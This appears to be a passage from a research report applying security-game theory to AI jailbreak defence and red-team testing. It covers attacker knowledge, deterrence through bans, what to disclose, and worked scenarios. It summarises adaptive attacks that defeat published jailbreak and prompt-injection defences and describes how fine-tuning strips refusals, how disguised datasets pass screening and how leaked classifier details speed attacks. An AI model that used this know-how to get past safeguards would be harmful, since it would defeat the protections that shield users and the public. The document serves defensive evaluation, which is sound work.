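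To guard against the attacker's errors, the defender can move its commitment slightly into the region where the attacker clearly prefers the response the defender wants. As the number of observations, n, grows, the defender can move closer to the boundary, and its payoff approaches the ideal. The most it could gain over the ideal payoff by exploiting the attacker's errors provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A defender whose strategy is well observed therefore gains little by trying to mislead attackers about it.

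*Pure or Unstable* (2026) generalises the warning. If the attacker's payoffs are fixed and the defender's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the defender's best commitment is almost certain to be either a pure strategy or an unstable mixed one. A mixed strategy is unstable here if the attacker has another equally good response that hurts the defender.

For a language model, whether it is safe to assume a fully informed attacker depends in practice on whether two attacks he likes equally are also equally bad for the company. Suppose the company loses exactly what the attacker gains, and also loses something when it wrongly blocks harmless requests. The game isn't zero-sum, but the assumption is still safe. The extra loss doesn't depend on which attack he chooses, so whenever he is indifferent between two attacks, the company is too, and a small error in what he observes can't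 hurt it much.

The test fails if attackers weigh effort that the company doesn't care about. An attacker might be indifferent between a laborious attempt to get instructions for a nerve agent and an easy attempt to get insults, but the company isn't. The test also fails if he might give up, since the company would much rather he did. In these cases, the company should leave a margin, for example by protecting the dangerous topic more strictly than it would need to against an attacker who knew its strategy.

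### What one query shows

These sampling models don't describe a chat service very well, because one observation in them reveals much more than one query to a chat service does. An and colleagues' attacker drives round all the entrances to an airport and sees every checkpoint in place that day. The equivalent for a jailbreaker would be to see how the running safeguards would treat every possible prompt, but a query shows him only how they treated one. In both papers, An and colleagues mention an attacker who observes only some of the targets, and leave that case to future work.

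This means k in Blum and colleagues' formula isn't the number of queries. In the earlier example, where only one of 100 candidate attacks gets past a fixed defence, a single observation of the kind in these models would reveal that attack, whereas a chat attacker who tries the candidates in random order needs about 50 queries on average. If the service redraws its safeguards for every query, an attacker who spreads 400 queries evenly over the 100 candidates gets only four results for each. At k = 4, the limit on the shortfall is about 1.98 out of a possible 2, so the company learns almost nothing from it. Even this way of converting queries to k is rough, because the attacker can drop unpromising candidates early, and the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who does that. None of this affects the guaranteed payoff in a zero-sum game, which doesn't depend on what the attacker has seen.

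The information-leakage model of Xu and colleagues, in which the attacker sees whether one target has a guard before he attacks, is closer to a query, but a jailbreaker can send many test prompts and choose each one based on the last. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) considers an attacker who sees a small subset of targets. It also explains that solving such a game as one large tree is impractical because the information sets grow exponentially with the number of guards, time steps and targets that might leak. This approach would be even less practical for a chat service, which accepts far more possible prompts than an airport has entrances.

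A reply also doesn't always identify the safeguard that produced it. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) separates two cases that the sampling models don't distinguish. The attacker sees the defender's output in both, but he knows which action produced it only if the choice is visible, and generally has to guess if it is hidden. The choice is hidden when a refusal looks the same whichever classifier caused it, and visible when an error code names the classifier. A modeller who assumes that every refusal fully reveals the defender's draw therefore overestimates what the attacker learned, especially on services that make all refusals look alike.

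The sampling models also treat watching and attacking as separate acts, and the airport police in them don't know when anyone is watching. But a jailbreaker's query is both an observation and an attempt, and the company can see it. The models therefore overstate how much he learns from each observation, and they leave out the chance that a query succeeds and the chance that the company stops him.

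## When the defender gains from being observed

In the investigation example, the company's payoff rose from 1 to 2.5 when the attacker could see its strategy, because he then stayed away. This is deterrence, which works by convincing people that an attack isn't worth the trouble. A company that keeps its whole defence secret may stop a larger share of attacks, but it may also have more attacks to deal with.

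### The chance at which an attacker gives up

Let c be the attacker's cost per query, v the value of a success to him, and s the chance that any one query succeeds. He needs 1/s queries on average, so he expects to spend c/s. Attacking is worthwhile only if this is less than v, so he gives up when

s < c/v.

If a query costs him $1 and a success is worth $10,000, the threshold is 1 in 10,000.

An attacker pays for lost accounts as well as queries. If every failure carries a 5% risk of losing an account that costs $20 to replace, that risk adds about $1 to the cost of each query. Without bans, an attacker can profit from continuing at a much lower chance of success. AISI's program attacked Anthropic's classifiers for about a twentieth of a cent per query. At that price, an attacker with a $10,000 prize would give up only if his chance of success per query was below 1 in 20 million.

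Whether the attacker starts depends on his estimate of s, the chance that a query succeeds. Suppose s is 1 in 20,000. If he knew this, he would expect to spend $20,000 to win $10,000, and he wouldn't start. But if he believes s is 1 in 1,000, he expects to spend only $1,000, so he starts. He may realise his mistake after 5,000 failures, which would be very unlikely if s were 1 in 1,000. By then he has spent $5,000, and the company has run a 22% risk that one of those queries would succeed. Both sides would have done better on average if he had known the true value of s.

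Secrecy helps the company in the opposite case, when its defence is weaker than attackers believe.

### Buying enough defence to deter

A company could try to remove every weakness instead of deterring attackers. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that this eventually works for a finite set of attacks, if the company always has a chance of finding each remaining weakness and its repairs are permanent. With a million possible attacks and at least a 1% chance of finding each one per round of testing, 1,843 rounds are enough to fix them all with 99% probability. But new features and longer conversations keep adding attacks, so some weakness may always remain. They therefore use a second model to work out how much testing and repair would make it pointless for an attacker to look for one.

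The company moves first. It chooses a rate m at which it finds weaknesses and a rate μ at which it repairs one that an attacker is already using. The attacker sees both rates and decides how much effort, a, to put into searching. Then the two sides race to find the same weakness. If each unit of effort adds r to the attacker's rate of discovery, he wins with probability ra/(ra + m). He can then use the weakness for an average time of 1/μ, until the company repairs it. If this use is worth w per unit of time and effort costs him k per unit, his expected payoff is

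(w/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ka.

Each extra unit of effort improves his chances by less than the one before. If the first bit of effort isn't worth its cost, no more will be either. That first bit earns him wr/(mμ) per unit and costs k, so he doesn't attack when

mμ ≥ wr/k.

Because only the product of the two rates matters, the company can deter him by finding weaknesses faster, repairing them faster, or both. Call the required product θ, and let an extra unit of discovery cost κ and an extra unit of repair cost η. The cheapest combination is

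m = √(ηθ/κ) and μ = √(κθ/η),

unless the company already exceeds one of these rates. For example, suppose that both rates start at 1, the product has to reach 4, and the costs are 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair:

| What the company improves | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery only | 4 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Repair only | 1 | 4 | 3.60 |
| Both, in the cheapest combination | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.59 |

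Deterrence isn't always worth its price. If the two costs rise to 1.5 and 2, and the company loses 8 for each unit of time that an attacker uses a weakness, deterring him costs 3.43. If the company instead buys less protection and accepts a one-in-three chance that he wins the race, its spending and expected losses total 3.03.

Majumdar and Chavan don't solve the version in which the attacker can't see the investment, but the example is simple enough to work out. With the original costs of 0.6 and 1.2 and the same loss of 8, the company can't fully deter the attacker. If he stayed away, the company would save money by cutting its testing, so he would expect that and attack. In equilibrium, he wins the race 23% of the time, and the company's spending and losses total 2.32. Being observed reduces that total by almost a third, to 1.59.

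A company can't always tell from the number of attacks whether deterrence is working. As a weak defender gets better at finding weaknesses, the attacker may at first search harder to keep up. If the required product is 4 and the repair rate is 1, raising the defender's discovery rate from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's effort by a third but lowers his chance of winning from 75% to 50%.

In the model, the attacker sees both rates exactly, repairs always work, and he stops benefiting once the company has repaired the weakness. This last assumption suits someone who sells access to a working jailbreak, but not someone who wants one set of weapon instructions, because he still has them after the repair. If his prize is a fixed amount v, the same calculation gives the condition m ≥ vr/k, and faster repair no longer helps deter him. The model also leaves out the losses from blocking honest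 users. Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

### When the attacker may misread the defence

Real attackers don't see a defence this clearly. In *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995), the basic finding is that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs in Bagwell's example. Here they are with a company as the leader and an attacker as the follower:

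| | Attacks | Stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Investigates | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |

This is the investigation game from the previous section with 3 added to each of the company's payoffs. The attacker's payoffs have changed too, but not in a way that affects his choices. He now sees whether the company is investigating, whereas before he saw how often it investigated. If he always sees this correctly, the company investigates, he stays away, and the company gets 5. If he sees nothing, the company doesn't investigate, he attacks, and the company gets 4.

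Now suppose that what the attacker sees is wrong 1% of the time. Investigating every time, which would get the company 5, is no longer part of an equilibrium. If the attacker were sure that the company always investigates, he would dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error and stay away. The company could then stop investigating and get 6. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, the company never investigates, the attacker always attacks, and the company gets 4. This is true however small the error rate is, as long as it isn't zero.

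Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In Bagwell's game, there is also an equilibrium in which the company investigates 99% of the time. When the attacker sees no investigation, he can no longer dismiss this as an error. The company may have investigated and he misread it (0.99 × 0.01), or it may really not have investigated (0.01 × 0.99). These are equally likely, so he is indifferent and stays away 49% of the time. When he sees an investigation, he always stays away. The company's payoff is

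3 + 2 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.49) ≈ 4.99,

and it would get the same by not investigating, so it has no reason to change its mix.

Noise therefore costs the company very little in this equilibrium, even when the attacker misreads the defence quite often:

| How often the attacker sees correctly | Company's payoff in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 4.50 |
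| 60% | 4 |

Below 75%, the equilibrium with frequent investigation disappears. Above 75%, it exists alongside Bagwell's and another in which the company rarely investigates, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which one will occur. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing between equilibria selects the one worth 4.99. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reports a similar result for games with several leaders and followers. Some outcomes of the game without noise disappear when a little noise is added, but in almost every game, the noisy version has an outcome close to at least one of them.

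Bagwell's problem comes from false information rather than missing information. In the model of Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker either sees the company's true strategy or knows that he has seen nothing, so he never has reason to dismiss what he sees.

### When looking costs something

An attacker may also have to spend time or money to learn about a defence. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which each side's effort raises its chance of winning a prize. The follower can pay to see the leader's effort. The leader loses the whole benefit of moving first, however small the fee.

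This happens because the leader has a single best level of effort, which the follower can work out without going to the trouble of observing it. The leader knows he won't look, so she has no reason to choose an effort meant to influence him, and both sides behave as they would in the simultaneous game. Randomising doesn't help her as it did in Bagwell's game, because she would always do better by choosing her best effort outright.

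The same argument applies to Majumdar and Chavan's race. If the attacker had to pay even one cent to learn the two rates, he would work out the company's best investment instead of paying. In the example, the company's total cost would rise from 1.59 to 2.32.

Commitment keeps its value if the follower can pay a small enough fee to see how effective the leader's effort was, because luck affects the result and he can't work it out in advance. Morgan and Várdy compare this to a long jumper who sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard she tried. For a company, the effort is its safety budget and the jump is how well its classifiers perform in tests. An attacker can guess that a large company spends a lot on safety, but not whether a new classifier turned out well, so he has a reason to read the test results.

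Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* lets the follower choose how precisely to observe the leader, at a cost that rises with precision, instead of choosing only between a perfect view and none. This is closer to a jailbreaker deciding how many test queries to send. If the leader is the favourite and randomises, there is an equilibrium in which the follower chooses an imperfect view and the leader does even better than when the follower sees everything. The result relies on false signals following the same probabilities as the leader's real choices, so it may not extend far beyond this model.

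These arguments also assume that the follower can deduce exactly what the leader will do. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that commitment loses its value in many standard games if the follower must give up a small part of its payoff to observe the leader's move, but regains it if the players are not fully rational. Real people might therefore simply respond to what they see, which the theory rules out.

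### How people respond to a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students in Berlin who played a game much like Bagwell's for money. Leaders chose between the action that pays off if followers respond to it and the equilibrium action of the simultaneous game. Each follower then received a signal of the leader's choice that was correct 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the session. Participants played five rounds, with a new partner each time, and another group played ten rounds with the 90% signal.

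Here is how many leaders chose the action that pays off only if followers respond to it:

| Accuracy of the signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, nobody chooses this action when there is noise. That described beginners with the 90% signal reasonably well, but not players with some experience. Followers mostly believed the signal. In the sessions with noise, they ignored the signal for this action in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on that. The results for experienced players were closer to van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, although too few followers received the other signal for a firm test. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions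 of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

Unlike the students, someone reading a company's safety claims doesn't know exactly how reliable the signal is and has more than two actions to choose from. Still, the experiment suggests that a company can benefit from deterrence even when attackers see its defence imperfectly. It may need time to build a reputation, since many leaders started to commit only after a few rounds.

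### Choosing what to disclose

A fact about a defence may discourage an attacker, or help him find an attack that works, or both. A company should want to publish facts that make attacking look less worthwhile without making it easier:

| Fact | Does it discourage him? | Does it help him search? |
|---|---|---|
| How long independent testers needed to find a jailbreak | Yes, if it was long | Very little |
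| Results of a public bounty | Yes, if few people succeeded | Little, unless the winning attacks leak |
| The risk of a ban after each failure | Yes | Little |
| How quickly the company repairs weaknesses | Yes, if he needs lasting access | Little |
| Which layer refused his prompt | No | A great deal |
| A classifier's score for his prompt | Rarely | A great deal |
| The exact number of flags that leads to a ban | Perhaps | Yes, because he can stop just short of it |

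Evidence that attacks rarely succeed deters attackers more when they also know that repeated attempts lead to bans. Anthropic's paid testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its production classifiers. At that success rate, an attacker would expect to spend only $99 if each attempt cost a twentieth of a cent, but $198,000 if bans raised the cost to $1. The test result alone might therefore encourage him. If Anthropic also shows that it bans people who keep trying, the same result should deter anyone whose prize is worth less than $198,000.

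The attacker also has to believe the company's claims. Every company would like attackers to think its defence is strong, so its own assurances are weak evidence. An outside tester with no stake in the result is more convincing, and so is a large bounty that stays unclaimed, because the company would have lost money if its claims were wrong.

Publishing results deters attackers only if the results are good. AISI's quick successes against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI reported in its system card, won't deter anyone. But if a company publishes only good results, attackers may take its silence as a sign of weakness. Bad results are also worth publishing because customers and governments need them to decide how far to trust a model, and other companies' models may have the same weakness.

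Deterrence may also just send attackers elsewhere. If a deterred fraudster switches to a rival's chatbot, the company has protected itself, but the victims are no better off. For the most dangerous topics, disclosure reduces total harm only if the alternatives are also well defended or can't give the same help.

In 2026, companies disclose facts of both kinds. Anthropic publishes bounty results and says how long testers spent on its models. OpenAI sensibly describes the steps it takes against risky accounts but keeps changing the thresholds. Both companies also return codes that help developers fix their products but can show an attacker that a classifier or an account check stopped him. This is probably the most damaging information they disclose, because knowing which layer refused can greatly shorten an attacker's search, as the two-layer calculation showed.

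The case for secrecy is strongest for details like these. Anthropic's argument that invisible safeguards can be narrower has some merit, but they can't deter anyone who doesn't know about them. Attackers can also discover secret details through enough queries or a single leak. This is one reason for Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

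A company can also disclose only part of its policy, such as a range for how often it reviews flagged accounts. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier's *The Limits of Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions rather than a single one. If the available sets are separate ranges that together cover every action, the leader's payoff lies between those of the simultaneous and sequential games. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so partial disclosure is not always a safe compromise.

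A company can get most of the deterrent effect of bans by publishing its randomised strategy while keeping the outcome of each draw secret. If it announces that each flag carries a 5% risk of account closure, an attacker knows his average loss from an attempt but not which attempt will end his account, as he would with a fixed limit.

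## Testing a defence at a stated level of attacker knowledge

An attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could see and how many queries he made. A company that has listed its commitments, worked out what its users can observe and estimated their query budgets can use this information to specify a test.

### Setting up the test

The instructions should list what the tester holds, sees and can change, because labels such as "black-box" are too loose. One attack uses token probabilities to guide its search. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls it grey-box, meaning that the attacker sees some internal signals but not the weights. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) apparently tests the same attack, but labels it black-box in a table and white-box in the text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) is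 more precise, stating that its attacker sees the model's weights and internal activity, the defence's detection thresholds, and the data used to set those thresholds.

The tester should attack the service as customers receive it, with its system prompt in place. Park and colleagues developed attacks on seven open models in their default state, then repeated them after adding ordinary instructions, such as a description of a personality. On Llama-2-7B, one instruction raised an attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. On Llama-3.1-8B, another instruction lowered a different attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. The large rise may be specific to the set of 50 requests used or to the method of judging success. With two other sets of requests and a cruder judge, the same attack never succeeded on Llama-2-7B, whatever the instruction.

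The query budget should come from the company's estimate of how many queries attackers can make, and the report should give success rates at several points up to that limit. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that researchers usually test each attack with its own budget, so a higher success rate may only reflect more queries. Attacks also differ in how much computation they use. Among the 13 that Xu, Hu and colleagues tested, the highest token use per request was about 500 times the lowest.

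Within that budget, the tester should be free to study each failure and redesign the attack around the defence. A tester who sees only replies should also be allowed to try prompts developed on other models, as *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) does, because real attackers can.

Another language model usually judges whether an attack worked, and it can make mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judging model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, mostly ones in which the attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as safe replies would have understated one attack type's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points against each defence. If the service can use tools, the tester also has to check the actions it took. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that such systems can take unsafe steps and still give a safe final reply.

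*Persona Guardrail* (2026) shows why it helps to report results separately for each level of knowledge. The paper tested a safeguard for AI agents against attackers who knew its general design, its exact model and prompt structure, or the exact wording of its list of intents. Knowing the list helped attackers most, but the safeguard still blocked over 85% of attacks by the most capable attacking model, and at least 90% in all other cases. Attackers who already knew that the safeguard was there gained nothing more from knowing its exact model. A company with these results would know to protect the list first. However, the attackers were commercial language models that refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so a more willing attacker might do better.

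### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to rely only on the key being secret, because a key is easy to replace. An army that loses a cipher machine can then issue new keys, but it would need a new machine if its security depended on the design.

A hidden classifier is more like the machine than the key, because retraining it takes time and the new version may have some of the old weaknesses. A random draw is more like a key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that a defence which draws fresh randomness for each input follows Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the attacker knows the probabilities, as he does in the classic sequential game. The paper allows other secrets, but says the defence's designers should explain why attackers won't learn them.

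The principle gives a cautious estimate because an attacker who learns more can always ignore it and do what he would have done anyway. For a fixed defence and a fixed query budget,

best success rate with partial knowledge ≤ best success rate with full knowledge.

A defence that withstands every fully informed attacker will also withstand less informed ones. This applies to how often attacks succeed, but not necessarily to how much harm they do, because the game may not be zero-sum.

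A test measures a defence against the best attack the tester found, which may be much weaker than the best possible attack. A white-box test with a poor attack can therefore make a defence look stronger than a black-box test with a good attack would.

The main objection to the principle is that it ignores how much effort an attacker needs to learn about a defence. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) argues that requiring a system to withstand unhindered probing makes security look like a game biased towards the attacker. Suppose one classifier takes 10 queries to beat and another takes 660,000. An attacker who knows everything about them beats both immediately, so a test that assumes full knowledge gives the same result for both. But for a service that bans users, the difference in queries may decide whether any attacker gets through.

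A company can meet this objection by testing at both levels. The full-knowledge result shows how much protection would remain after a leak, and the gap between the two results shows how much protection the secrets add until then. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's advice. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) explains that he warned against secrecy as the main protection, so it can still be one measure among many.

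### Adaptive attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team tested two defences against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection (hidden instructions).

Most of the defences failed. The two jailbreak defences were RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the previously reported attack success rate was 2%, but the new attack succeeded 96% of the time.

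For seven of the other defences, the researchers compared a fixed attack with a search that adapted to the defence. These are the results when the defended agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 |
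| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (reruns the agent on a dummy task) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out cases in which 800 queries weren't enough. PIGuard had a better result, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

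The attackers had different information in different tests. One attacking model, used on RPO, Circuit Breakers and two other defences, read the method section of each defence's paper and learned from scores based partly on token probabilities. When the search attacked a classifier, it received the classifier's verdict and confidence score. Nobody told the more than 500 people who entered a competition whether a defence was running, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. In the 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%.

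Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access (full access, replies with token probabilities, and replies alone), but they don't report each defence's results at each level. They come closest with MELON, whose protection relies on the attacker not knowing about the dummy task. On Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker hadn't been told about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Adapting the attack to what the attacker observed therefore added 53 percentage points, and knowing the design added another 19.

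They also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Many of these attacks would probably work with less, since they needed few queries. But the tests didn't include banning attackers, and some models were harder to attack than others. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

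### The same models at different levels of access

Park and colleagues tried three attacks on the same seven models, each with a different level of access. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that each attack got answered, with the models in their default state:

| Model | PAIR (replies only) | LAA (token probabilities) | AutoDAN (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
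| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

LAA beat the white-box attack on six of the seven models. An attacker who has the weights can also run LAA, since they can calculate the token probabilities, so a tester should report the best result from all the attacks available at each level. The average success rate of the best attack on each model is 10% with replies only, 69% with token probabilities and 71% with full access, so nearly all the benefit of greater access in this test came from the token probabilities.

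However, the first figure depends heavily on how well the tester used the replies. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran PAIR on three of the same models and got much higher success rates of 37% on Llama-3-8B, 51% on Qwen2.5-7B and 79.5% on Mistral-7B, though they used different requests and judged success differently. ReNeLLM, another attack that needs only replies, reached 66%, 82% and 91% on the same three models. A low black-box result may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the model's defences.

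An attacker's limited access can also be mistaken for a model's robustness. In the same study, the attack that uses token probabilities succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models but no more than 5% of the time on four others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini. The researchers credit better safety training, but all four models are closed, so the attack may have had less information. ReNeLLM still succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% of the time on o1-mini. Access can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 is also closed and the token-probability attack succeeded on it 95% of the time.

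*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between white-box and black-box attacks on a defence against prompt injection, but it tested only 30 cases of each. If both kinds of attack had a true success rate of about 10%, the measured rates could differ by 15 percentage points by chance, so the test could miss a real difference of that size. The black-box attacker also learned from a grader whether each attempt had worked, which a real attacker would have to infer from ordinary-looking replies.

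### How a test can mislead

A fixed list of old attacks is easy to run, but companies can train their models against it. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that fixed disguises almost never worked on either of these newer models, and that attacks that adapted to the replies did best. Because results can change between versions, a company should repeat its tests for each release. A single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

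Another mistake is to withhold information that attackers already have from testers, most commonly the system prompt. *Just Ask* (2026) found that telling four leading models not to reveal their prompts made the extracted copies only 6% less accurate on average. Testers should therefore have the system prompt from the start, along with anything else that has leaked or that outsiders can easily extract.

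Companies often exempt testers' accounts from bans, as in AISI's attack on two commercial classifiers, so the results don't apply to ordinary customers. The opposite mistake is to test from one ordinary account, have it banned after 40 queries, and report that no attack succeeded. A company can avoid both mistakes by letting an exempt tester run the full attack, recording every flag, and working out afterwards when its ban rule would have stopped the tester. This is only an approximation, because an attacker who could be banned would probably choose queries more carefully.

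Black-box results are also unreliable for a model whose weights the company later publishes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open-weight models using only prompts and replies, because people often use such models through hosted services. That is reasonable for those services, but anyone can download all seven models and, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes, change their parameters or internal activity directly. Cai and colleagues suggest that classifiers before and after a model can protect it even from white-box attackers, but this works only if the person running the model leaves them on.

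### Three worked deployments

The following three deployments and all their numbers are imaginary. The first company publishes a model's weights. The second runs the same model on its own servers, behind a hidden classifier, and connects it to private customer records. The third keeps a newer model's weights secret and offers both fine-tuning and chat.

| | Downloadable model | Same model, hosted | Private model with fine-tuning |
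|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The weights, permanently | The weights; the classifier for 30 days; a 5% ban risk per flag | The base model, screening rule and training procedure for 30 days; the same chat safeguards |
| What the attacker sees | The whole model | The weights, and whether the service blocks each query | Verdicts on his datasets, and replies |
| What he can change | Everything | His prompts | His prompts and the training data |
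| Queries needed | 20,000 per harmful answer, or $50 of fine-tuning | 2,000 on average | 5 datasets on average |
| Queries available | 5 million for $500 | About 200 | 12 datasets |
| Game that fits | Sequential, with editing added | Sequential for the model; nearly simultaneous for the classifier | Nearly simultaneous for the first dataset; closer to sequential after each verdict |
| Test | White-box attacks and retraining, before release | Adaptive attacks at several query budgets, with and without a copy of the classifier | Repeated dataset submissions, then attacks on the tuned model |

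An attacker can easily afford to get past the refusals of a downloadable model. Each run on his own computer costs a hundredth of a cent, so the 20,000 runs needed for one answer cost $2. Fine-tuning costs $50 but removes the refusals for every request, so it is cheaper for anyone who wants more than 25 answers.

The test therefore has to measure what the model can do once it stops refusing. The testers retrain it with budgets of $500 and $50,000 and ask it difficult questions about weapons. They also retrain the best existing open model, which OpenAI did not do when it tested gpt-oss. If the new model scores 40% and the existing one 38%, publishing the new model gives attackers little, but if it scores 60%, the company has good reason to keep the weights private.

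**The same model behind a classifier.** The attacker wants the customer records, which he can't download. He practises on his own copy of the model until he has many prompts that work on it. One in 2,000 of these also gets past the classifier, but he can't tell which. He has ten accounts, and each lasts for about 20 flagged queries, so he can send about 200. If he picks prompts at random, his chance of success is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

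The company should test several other attackers as well:

| Attacker | Queries to the service | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Has ten accounts | 200 | 10% |
| Has 100 accounts | 2,000 | 63% |
| Is exempt from bans | 20,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Has a copy of the classifier | 1, after practising offline | Nearly 100% |

Any one of these figures would mislead if the company published it alone, since the first suggests a fairly strong defence and the last suggests almost none. Together they show that the company depends on bans and on keeping the classifier secret, so it should spend money on linking accounts and guarding the classifier's weights. The first figure is for a single attacker. If 50 such attackers try in the same month, each choosing prompts independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

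**The private model with fine-tuning.** The attacker can't practise on this model, so his chance of success through chat is at most the 10% he had before. But he can also submit training data. One in five of his disguised datasets passes the screening and teaches the model to give harmful answers that the classifier misses. He has three accounts, and the company closes each one after its fourth rejected dataset, so he can make 12 attempts. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%, even if he learns nothing from the rejections.

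A company that tested only the chat service would report an attack success rate of 10% or less, although an attacker could succeed 93% of the time by fine-tuning. Testers therefore need to attack through both the chat service and fine-tuning, and report each result separately. The fine-tuning tests should include datasets in which every example is harmless on its own.

Suppose the company improves its screening so that only one disguised dataset in 100 gets through. The attacker's chance through fine-tuning falls to 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%, about the same as through chat. Tightening the screening further would then do little unless the company also improved the chat safeguards. The testers should also run honest customers' datasets through the new screening, because it may reject many of them too.
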